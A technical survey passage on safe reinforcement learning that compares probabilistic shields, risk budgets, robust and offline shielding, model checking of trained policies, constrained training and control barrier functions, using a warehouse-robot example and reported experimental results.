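- The pessimistic shield requires a reduction of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.2305, a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield makes the robot drive slowly. This gives a reduction of 0.081, and the shield then lets the robot drive quickly in the second corridor.

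### Saturated shields and how to build them

At the junctions, a shield could permit accelerating on the left and block it on the right. The risk would then be at most 0.5, and permitting anything more would push the risk above the threshold. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it is safe but would become unsafe if it left any further policy unchanged. They prove that every MDP with an achievable threshold has at least one saturated shield.

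There are usually many saturated shields. At the junctions, for example, a shield can permit accelerating with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p from 0 to 1. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than all the others, so the designer has to decide which risks are most useful to the agent.

Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds choices from a log of earlier runs:

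1. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
2. Calculate the highest risk that any agent could have if the shield also permitted this choice.
3. Keep the addition if this risk is at or below the threshold, and otherwise reject it.

If the log contains accelerating on the left and then on the right, the method accepts the first entry, which raises the highest risk to 0.5, and rejects the second, which would raise it to 1. If the order were reversed, it would accept accelerating on the right instead. Every intermediate shield is safe, and the process converges towards a saturated shield. But an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk that the agent needs later.

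The shield can also grow while the agent trains, without a log from earlier runs. This online version blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the episode, it applies the three steps above and may permit the choice from the next episode on.

Updating the shield during an episode would not be safe. A robot that reached the left junction could update the shield to allow accelerating there, then accelerate immediately. It could do the same if it reached the right junction instead. Each update would look safe on its own, but the robot would crash in either case.

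### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone delivery tasks. Each task had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that preferred safe choices and one that acted at random. In every task, some policy could avoid all risk. The shield of Jansen and colleagues therefore behaved like the classical one, because it limits an action's risk to a multiple of the lowest risk, and any multiple of zero is zero. They also tested an additive version, which permits an action if its risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a set amount.

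For the greedy agent in the smaller drone task, with a threshold of 0.2, the results were:

| Shield | Risk | Actions permitted | Guarantees the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | All | No |
| Additive local | 0.240 | About 100% | No |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | About 100% | No |
| Classical | 0 | 21% | Yes |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | Yes |
| Memoryless, built from a log | 0.054 | 24% | Yes |
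| Online | 0.160 | 54% | Yes |
| With memory, built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | Yes |

The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulations, which is why the optimistic shield appears slightly worse than no shield. The additive shield did not change the agent's risk. The online shield kept the risk below the threshold and allowed more than twice as many actions as the classical shield. Memory made a large difference, although a memoryless shield was sometimes enough for the battery-powered device.

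The online shield's advantage over the classical shield was much smaller for strict thresholds. At 0.01, it permitted 21.4% of the greedy drone's actions, compared with 20.7% for the classical shield. In the larger drone task with a threshold of 0.2, the additive shield permitted 92% of the greedy agent's actions, compared with 73% for the online shield, and still reduced the agent's risk from 0.912 to 0.139. But the additive method does not guarantee that risk stays below the threshold. For the battery-powered device with a threshold of 0.01, it left the greedy agent's risk at 0.479.

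The new shields need more computing power. On the smaller drone task, the online shield handled about 700 queries per second, including simulation time, and the classical shield about 2,700. The online shield added 432 megabytes of memory and the classical one less than 2. These computing and memory needs depend more on how much information the shield has to store than on the size of the model. The larger drone task has 87,000 states instead of 1,859, but the online shield needed only 99 megabytes for it. The online shield also slows down as episodes get longer. On the smaller task, it handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes but only 300 with 200-step episodes.

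The shields built from a log also need data. For most agents, they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps, but the greedy drone's shield needed more.

### Shields from stochastic games and current tools

A designer can also compute a shield from a stochastic game, in which other people or machines in the environment act as the opponent. The risk of an action is then the lowest risk the agent can guarantee after taking it, whatever the opponent does.

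In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) added such shields to Tempest, a tool built on the model checker Storm. Because ordinary value iteration can understate a risk, Tempest now uses algorithms that bound the error, based on the work of Eisentraut and colleagues. According to Pranger and Könighofer, Tempest is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. PRISM-games can find good policies in games, but it has no built-in way to export the full set of permitted actions that a shield needs.

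The new Python library TempestPy connects these shields to standard reinforcement-learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety specification and a threshold, and the library computes the risk of every action once, before training. It can then act as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky actions.

Pranger and Könighofer state that the shield enforces the chosen threshold however the environment behaves. This is true when the threshold is zero. With a positive threshold, the total risk can exceed the threshold, as it did in the corridors, because the shield checks each action separately. To limit the total risk, the shield has to track a risk budget.

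They tested the library in two grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

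The library generates the model automatically for grid worlds of this kind. For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. An error in this function would make the shield look up the risks for the wrong state. Tempest also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states compactly.

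## Shields with a risk budget and shields built from learned models

A shield has trouble limiting total risk because it has no information about what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by making the agent plan its risk in advance. The agent receives a risk budget, the amount of risk it may still take, and divides it among the states it might enter next.

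### Dividing the budget

The shield adds the budget q to the state s to form the pair (s, q). The budget starts at the safety threshold δ. Before training, a program computes an upper bound β(s) on the lowest possible risk from each state s, with β = 1 in every unsafe state. As with a certificate, a Bellman update must not raise this bound in any state.

At each step, the agent chooses a probability π(a) for every action a and a budget q(t) for every possible next state t. The shield accepts the choice if each q(t) lies between β(t) and 1 and

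Σₐ π(a) Σₜ P(s, a, t) × q(t) ≤ q.

The average next budget therefore cannot exceed the current one. The budget for t also cannot be lower than β(t), the lowest risk the agent may be able to achieve there. An unsafe state always requires a budget of 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts at the dock with a budget of 0.05. The bound β is 0 at the dock, aisle and goal. "Go" always leads to the aisle, so the robot can take its whole budget there. If it then crosses with probability x, assigns 0 to the goal and assigns d to the dock, the condition is

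x × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) + (1 − x) × d ≤ 0.05.

With d = 0, the robot can cross with probability 0.5. If it goes back instead, its budget is 0 and the condition on every later visit is 0.1x ≤ 0, so it never crosses. It reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and crashes with probability 0.05.

The robot can also spread its risk over several visits. If it crosses with probability 0.25 on the first visit, it can keep a budget of 0.025/0.75 = 1/30 for its return to the dock, which allows it to cross with probability 1/3 on the second visit. Its total probability of crossing is again 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. In the original model, the robot needed memory to achieve any risk between 0 and 0.1. Here it needs only its current state and budget, because the budget records what it needs from the past.

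The set of permitted probabilities changes with the budget, which is awkward for a neural network with a fixed number of outputs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that every permitted mixture of actions is an average of permitted mixtures of at most two actions. The network picks two actions, and the shield gives the first one as much probability as the budget allows. If the network picks "cross" and then "back" with d = 0, the shield gives "cross" a probability of 0.5.

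### Why the total risk stays within the threshold

Let rₙ(s, q) be the probability that an agent in state s with budget q reaches an unsafe state within n steps. We can show by induction that rₙ(s, q) ≤ q. For n = 0, the probability is 1 in an unsafe state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 in any other state. If the claim holds for n steps, then in any safe state

rₙ₊₁(s, q) = Σₐ π(a) Σₜ P(s, a, t) × rₙ(t, q(t)) ≤ Σₐ π(a) Σₜ P(s, a, t) × q(t) ≤ q.

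As n grows, rₙ tends to the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so the total risk from the start is at most δ. This bound does not depend on how well the agent performs its task, so it also holds during training.

The agent always has at least one permitted choice. It can take the action with the lowest average β and assign β(t) to each next state t. Since a Bellman update does not raise β, this average is at most β(s), which is at most q.

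*RECREG* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a simpler scheme. The shield switches between the agent's policy and a backup policy that already meets the threshold, and each time step has its own risk allowance. If the allowances add up to at most δ, the total risk is at most δ. The sum can overstate the total risk, which leaves part of the budget unused. For example, the robot that spreads its risk over two visits takes a risk of 0.025 on the first and 0.033 on the second, which add up to 0.058. Its total risk is only 0.05, because it makes the second visit with probability 0.75.

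### When the shield cannot start

The shield can start only if β at the initial state is at most δ, and unmerged end components can keep β above δ. For the warehouse robot, interval iteration on the original model leaves the upper bound stuck at 0.1. That bound is valid and passes the certificate test, since min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1, but it exceeds the robot's budget of 0.05, so the shield cannot start. If the program first merges the safe end components, β becomes 0 and the shield can start.

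Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used interval iteration in their experiments without this difficulty, because their models had only trivial end components. The extra step is needed for models in which the agent can move among the same states indefinitely.

Replacing the upper bound with an estimate from ordinary value iteration would be worse. For the robot on ice, that estimate can be 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.05 would start even though no policy meets the threshold. Each failed attempt to move would use up a little of the budget, and after about 693,000 failures the robot would have no permitted choice left.

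### What the agent has to declare

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that uses only the agent's past and current choices cannot always be both safe and fully permissive. A budget shield avoids this limit because the agent also declares how much risk it plans to take in each possible next state.

In the example with two junctions and a threshold of 0.5, the robot has to declare its budgets in the hall, l for the left junction and r for the right, and the shield requires 0.5l + 0.5r ≤ 0.5. A robot that will accelerate only on the left declares 1 and 0. One that will accelerate with probability 0.5 at either junction declares 0.5 and 0.5. A robot that will accelerate at both would have to declare 1 and 1, and the shield rejects this before the robot leaves the hall. If the robot declares 1 and 0 but then tries to accelerate on the right, the shield blocks it.

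Unlike the shields that Heck and colleagues build from a log, this shield lets the agent learn which risks are worth taking. But the agent also has to learn to set budgets. An agent that has already finished training does not set any, so a designer cannot simply attach the shield to it.

If β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the threshold, even among policies with unlimited memory, because any safe policy's true risk in each next state can be used as the budget. If β is approximate, the best reward under the shield approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold. Without that margin, even a tiny error can stop the shield from starting. With a threshold of 0, for example, a bound of one in a million at the dock would do this.

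### Training with a known safety model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation on a data-streaming task, several grid worlds with bombs or lava, and a version of Pac-Man. The shielded agents met thresholds ranging from 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training and afterwards, and in the grid worlds they came close to the highest possible reward. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially when lava lay on the shortest route to the goal. The safety model for Pac-Man left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states.

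Two standard methods that train under a limit on expected cost also learned to respect the limit, but not to earn high rewards. With a much looser threshold of 0.5, one of them, constrained policy optimisation, found the best policy in two environments, though far more slowly than the shielded agent. In the harder grid worlds, neither method converged within a million steps. The comparison favours the shielded agent because its shield is given the safety-relevant probabilities at the start, while the other methods have to learn about danger from experience.

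### Budgets for uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to robust MDPs, in which each action has a set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities. The shield now applies the worst member of each set:

Σₐ π(a) × max over P in U(s, a) of Σₜ P(t) × q(t) ≤ q.

The 1,000 test crossings give an upper limit of about 0.152 on the crash probability. With a risk budget of 0.05 and nothing reserved for later, the robot can therefore attempt the crossing with probability about one third. If the true crash probability is 0.1, its actual risk is 0.033 and it reaches the goal with probability 0.30, compared with 0.45 when it knows the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the tighter Clopper-Pearson intervals, which would raise the chance of reaching the goal to 0.35.

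The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield accepts keeps the risk at or below δ for all probabilities in the sets, and that the agent always has a permitted choice. This holds even if the probabilities change during a run, as long as they stay within the sets. The theorem requires that the safety model is finite, that a worst-case Bellman update does not raise β, and that β is at most δ at the initial state. If the sets come from samples, the guarantee holds with the probability that every set contains the true values. As in the previous sections, the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound p_min on their probabilities.

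The optimality theorem compares the shield with any policy that is safe for all probabilities in the sets. Let e be the largest error in β, let s₀ be the initial state, and suppose that the total reward always lies between −B and B. The shield then costs the agent at most

2B × e / (e + δ − β(s₀))

in expected reward. For δ = 0.05, e = β(s₀) = 0.001 and B = 1, this is 0.04. If β is exact, the shield costs nothing. A further theorem compares the shield with the best safe policy for the true probabilities. The loss then also depends on the width of the sets, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

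Optimality requires two conditions that soundness does not. First, β(s₀) must be strictly below δ. Second, if the safety model leaves out part of the environment, the history of the simplified model must determine the full history. Suppose a display in the aisle shows whether the prize at the goal is large or small, each with probability 0.5, and the safety model omits the display. A robot that crosses only for a large prize has a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. But the shield has no information about how often the prize is large, so it limits the probability of crossing to 0.5 whatever the display shows. The robot is still safe, but it wins the large prize only half as often as it could.

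### Why point estimates are not enough

A simpler approach is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the robot has made only 20 test crossings. If the true crash probability is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that it has not crashed. A shield based on the observed frequency would then treat crossing as risk-free and always permit it, so the actual risk would be 0.1 instead of 0.05. The 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data goes up to 0.233, so a robust shield would let the robot cross with probability at most 0.21.

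Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on two variants each of the streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man. A simulator provided from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. Agents with shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. Agents with robust shields met the threshold. They earned lower rewards when samples were few, but with more samples their rewards came close to those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

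Each safety estimate came from only 15 episodes, and a policy with a risk of 0.05 has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The tests can therefore reveal large violations, but the evidence that the robust shields meet a strict threshold comes mainly from the theorem.

With too few samples, the robust method sometimes produced no shield, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if it had to cross and the threshold were 0.12. Its true risk of 0.1 would be acceptable, but the upper limit of 0.152 would exceed the threshold, so the shield could not start until the engineer collected more data.

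### Learning about risk during training

The robust shield protects an agent only after someone has collected the samples. Other methods learn about risk while the agent trains, so their guarantees are weaker at first.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget but does without a model. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest expected cost of each action, and the shield uses this estimate in place of β. The budget limits expected cost, so a single run may cost more than the budget. For example, if an action earns 1 and costs 1, and the limit is 0.5, the best policy takes the action half the time. A shield that limited the cost of every run would forbid it. The proven bound on expected cost during training depends on the critic's accuracy. Agents stayed within their limits in the experiments, but there is no reason to expect this with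 an untrained critic in a new environment.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a model from the agent's own experience. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The method repeats a loop:

1. Estimate an interval for each transition probability from all the data so far.
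2. Compute a shield that permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action in a state qualifies, permit those within 0.01 of the safest.
3. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes under this shield, record every transition, and return to step 1.

At first the shield has no data and almost every action looks too dangerous, so it relies mostly on the fallback rule in step 2, with little information about which actions are safer. The agent also ignores the shield on 5% of steps and takes a random action instead. The method therefore gives no safety guarantee in early training.

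The unshielded steps are deliberate, because a cautious shield blocks actions for which it has too little data. If the agent never tries such an action, there will never be enough data to show that the action is safe. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random exploration to actions the shield permitted, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes.

Even with accurate estimates, the shield would not limit the total risk, because it ignores risks already taken. By default, it uses intervals that adapt quickly to new data but have no stated confidence level. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality have a stated confidence level, but they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

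In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The final policies varied more. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2% of the unshielded agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with 3.9% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. The adaptive shield also reduced the reward from 30.35 to 8.27, while the agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86. In an aircraft task, the adaptive shield mostly used its fallback rule, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the 5% limit.

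The number of steps that the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at each of 100 steps:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
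| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The best interval between shield updates depended on the task. Updating every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 12.9% to 7.0% in the aircraft task, but raised it from 0% to 8.2% in the gravity task.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records, such as logs of an earlier controller, and does not act until it is deployed. Training therefore causes no accidents, though the earlier controller may have caused some. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield for this setting in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and use Hoeffding's inequality to construct an interval MDP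 from the records.

The specification is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield permits an action if its worst-case probability of success is above 1 − θ, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every permitted action also meets this limit under the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that each state has at least one such action. When a state has none, their program permits the actions closest to the limit, without the theorem's guarantee.

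This guarantee applies to each action separately, so risks can add up over many actions, as with other local shields. The robust budget shield can also use data from earlier runs, and it would limit the total risk, but only for an agent that declares budgets.

Galesloot and colleagues added their shield to two algorithms for safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to perform much worse than the old policy that produced the data, which may itself be dangerous. One of the algorithms, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the data contain too few examples of an action, and improves on it elsewhere. The shielded version first removes all blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the permitted actions.

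They tested both algorithms with and without the shield on four benchmarks with 26 to about 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield generally improved the average result and the average of the worst ten runs, especially with small datasets. In the largest benchmark, a simplified Pac-Man, the worst ten shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run for every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two versions usually performed about equally.

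These results measure reward, which reflects safety only indirectly. Unsafe states carried negative rewards, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes entered one. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. On randomly generated models, even the shielded policies had slightly negative averages when data were scarce, because many actions in these models could eventually lead to a trap.

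More data did not always improve the shielded version of the old policy. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed more actions under the fixed limit θ, and on some benchmarks the policy's performance fell. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ to suit small datasets and found it difficult to choose a value that also worked well for large ones.

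## Verifying a trained policy and training under constraints

A designer can let an agent train freely and then check the finished policy, instead of restricting the agent's actions with a shield. Checking a policy is easier than finding a safe one, because the agent's choices are already fixed.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

If a policy π is memoryless, the probability of moving from state s to state t in one step is

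P_π(s, t) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s, a, t).

These probabilities define a Markov chain. The chain has no actions, so closed, strongly connected sets of states take the place of end components. Unlike end components, these sets never overlap. Almost every run eventually enters one of these sets and stays in it.

If the warehouse robot tosses a fair coin on each visit to the aisle, the only such sets are "goal" and "crash". Its risk r satisfies r(dock) = r(aisle) and r(aisle) = 0.5 × r(dock) + 0.05, which again gives 0.1.

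If the robot always goes back, the equations only require the dock and aisle to have the same risk. A program therefore first finds all states that cannot reach "crash" and sets their risk to 0. The remaining equations always have exactly one solution, so the program doesn't need to collapse end components.

### Querying a network state by state

A trained policy is usually a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs an action or a probability for each action. A model checker can build the chain without analysing the network's internal structure:

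1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and record its output.
3. Look up the possible next states and their probabilities in the MDP, and add them to the chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state that could affect the result.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each year, the agent decides whether to leave each bridge alone, repair it or replace it, within a budget that refills every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for bridge failure has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds.

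The probability that a bridge fails is 0.0355 under the trained policy and 0 under the best possible one. The trained policy therefore meets a threshold of 0.05 but not 0.01. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so the figures do not describe real bridges.

Gross also altered the network's input so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years, and the failure probability rose to 0.075. This suggests that the agent had learned to neglect maintenance near the end of the plan, because failures after the end don't reduce its reward. A bound for 20 years may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of failure in year 21.

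Many trained policies choose actions at random, so checking only the most likely action in each state can miss unsafe behavior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) demonstrates this with a policy trained on the arcade game Crazy Climber. Checking only the most likely actions produced a chain of 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. Including every action with positive probability produced a chain of 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1, because even rare mistakes can make a collision certain when there is no time limit.

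The correct chain contained every state of the full MDP, so following the policy did not reduce the number of states. Building and checking the chain took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it spent on building. Checking the full MDP without the network took 0.4 seconds, but that gives only the worst result over all policies.

The method works for any memoryless policy that a program can query. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose actions, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies it to policies that language models write. Recurrent networks are harder to verify because they store their memory as a list of real numbers. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the computation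 needed to convert this memory into a finite one grows exponentially with the length of the list.

A policy can be optimal in the model and still be doubtful. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy on a 717-state model derived from about 17,000 patient records. Under this policy, patients in the model survived with probability 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve there. But in 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced the policy network was the amount of fluid the patient had just received. The agent may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that might not work for patients whom the model describes poorly.

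### Continuous states

The position and speed of a real robot can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot query the network for each one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, such as all positions from 3 to 5 metres combined with all speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second. Their method assumes that the equations of motion are known and that hardware faults occur at random. For example, an action might have no effect with probability p.

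The network may choose different actions in different parts of a box, so the program divides each box into regions where the action is the same and calculates which boxes the system could enter from each region. Each region becomes a choice in the abstract model, which is therefore an MDP again. These choices represent missing information about the exact state, not decisions by the agent.

Suppose a robot crosses an aisle only if the nearest cart is more than 4 metres away, and crossing carries a crash risk of 0.1. A box covering distances from 3 to 5 metres has two choices, "back" and "cross". The model checker uses the worse choice and assigns the whole box a risk of 0.1 for the next step. This is a correct upper bound, but it is too high for a robot 3.5 metres from the cart. Splitting the box at 4 metres lowers the bound to 0 for the nearer half.

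Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in the abstract MDP is at least the true failure probability from any starting state in the box. Their bounds cover a fixed number of steps. With no time limit, the end components of the abstract MDP would again need special treatment.

If the policy is stochastic, its action probabilities also vary across the states in a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP as the abstract model.

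*DARSY* (2026) shows how large such abstractions have become, although it computes its own policy instead of checking a trained network. It uses samples to build an interval MDP for a simple car that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. With 127,501 abstract states, the proven lower bound on the success probability rose from 0.356 to 0.918 and then to 0.991 as the number of samples increased. On a temperature-control task with 100,000 samples, one type of abstraction gave a lower bound of 0 and another gave 0.738, so a poor bound may reflect the abstraction rather than the policy.

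The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten intervals per variable give 1,000 boxes for three variables and 10¹² for twelve. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent a robot's environment faithfully.

Cameras add thousands of inputs. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a trained network that brakes a car using camera images. They replaced the camera with a learned model that generates an image for each state and each setting of conditions such as lighting. They then divided the starting states into cells. For each cell, their program either found a run that fails or tried to prove that all runs are safe.

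With an older image model, the program settled every cell in a greyscale version of the task, while the best earlier tool had left 38% of them unsettled. With the new image model, it settled over 80% of the cells in the colour version. These are worst-case results without probabilities, and they apply to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would record.

Most other tools for neural networks check a single decision, for example that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these the most mature tools in the field, but warn that a policy can pass the check at every step and still become unsafe because small errors accumulate.

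### Constraints during training

Many designers instead train an agent under a limit d on its expected cost, a problem known as a constrained MDP. The usual method combines the expected reward R(π) and the expected cost C(π) of a policy π in the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a penalty per unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to increase L. After each episode, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

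For the warehouse robot, suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the cost of a crash is 1 and the limit is 0.05. As with a fixed penalty, the robot's best policy is to always cross if λ is below 9 and never cross if λ is above 9.

Suppose λ starts at 0, changes by C(π) − d after each episode, and the robot always follows the best policy for the current λ. The robot then crosses in each of the first 180 episodes, with a crash risk of 0.1 each time, until λ reaches 9. This leads to 18 expected crashes, although the limit allows only 9. λ then stays near 9, and the robot switches between always and never crossing. Its average risk approaches 0.05, but no single policy it uses has that risk. If training stops while its policy is to cross, the final policy has a risk of 0.1.

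Practical algorithms change the policy more gradually and have to learn the costs from experience. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, prove a bound for an agent that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the limit itself, such as a car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. With high probability, the accumulated violation over T episodes,

Σₜ (C(πₜ) − d),

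grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero.

This allows many unsafe episodes at the start. An agent that exceeds its limit by 1 in each of the first 100 episodes and then meets it exactly has an accumulated violation of 100 after 10,000 episodes, which is the square root of the number of episodes. The sum also lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. Zuo and He cite other work that counts only the episodes above the limit, which prevents this offsetting but still permits early violations.

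The bound can also be too large to be useful for many episodes. With one constraint, 100 states, 20 steps per episode and at most two possible next states per action, one of its terms is about 5,700 × √T after T episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 20, so the total violation can't exceed 20T, and this term is larger than that until about 80,000 episodes.

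A limit on expected cost usually bounds risk only indirectly, but *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an expectation equals a probability. The paper treats every violation as permanent and gives a reward of 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one. The mean payoff of almost every run is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe forever. This probability is 0.9 for a warehouse robot that crosses on its first visit. The paper computes the best policy by linear programming, which requires a finite model with known probabilities.

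### Control barrier functions

Engineers who control continuous motion often use a relative of the shield, the control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. From every safe state, there must be an action that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state),

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. A safety filter replaces any action that violates this condition with the closest one that meets it. After k steps, h is at least ρᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

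Suppose h is a slow robot's distance from a wall and ρ = 0.9. At 1 metre from the wall, the robot may advance at most 10 centimetres in the next step. If the policy proposes 30 centimetres, the filter reduces this to 10. After ten steps, the robot is still at least 35 centimetres from the wall. With ρ = 0, the filter would act only when the next state would be unsafe, as a classical shield does.

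For a fast vehicle, distance alone is not a valid barrier function, because the vehicle may be unable to stop in time. A vehicle travelling at 4 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop, so h has to subtract that distance. The algorithm for a classical shield finds such dangerous states automatically, but with a barrier function the designer usually has to supply h.

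In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a barrier function to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation. A filter corrected unsafe actions, and an additional reward encouraged the agent to propose safe ones. They removed the filter before running the policy on the physical robot, because humanoids have little computing power to spare and imprecise estimates of their own state. The robot still avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would make ordinary policies fail.

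The result is evidence that agents can learn to act safely from a filter, but the guarantee no longer applies to the robot without the filter. Even during training, the theorem covers only a simplified model in which the agent sets its velocity directly. It also allows h to fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the simulator's time step gets smaller.

Barrier functions are difficult to use when a robot acts on camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that there may be no model of the robot's motion and no simple formula for harm such as spilling. In one example, a learned filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents, but also kept it from lifting the bag.

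### How the methods compare

| Method | When the guarantee holds | Model needed | What it bounds | Size handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a trained policy, finite states | After training, for that policy only | Transition probabilities | Probability | 40,960 states |
| Abstraction of continuous states | After training, usually for a limited time | Equations of motion, or samples | Probability or worst case | 127,501 abstract states, for a computed policy |
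| Constrained training | On average over the training episodes | None in advance | Expectation | Neural policies in practice, small finite models in proofs |
| Control barrier function | At every step while the filter runs | Equations of motion and a valid h | Worst case | Humanoid robot, through a simplified model |
| Classical shield | During training and use | Possible transitions | Worst case | 87,000 states |
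| Shield with a risk budget | During training and use | Transition probabilities or intervals | Probability | Over 100,000 states |

Constrained training needs the least prior knowledge but does not protect the agent in any particular episode. A shield protects the agent from the start of training, but only if someone has already modelled the dangers. Checking a trained policy needs a similar model and cannot prevent accidents during training, so it suits agents that train in a simulator.

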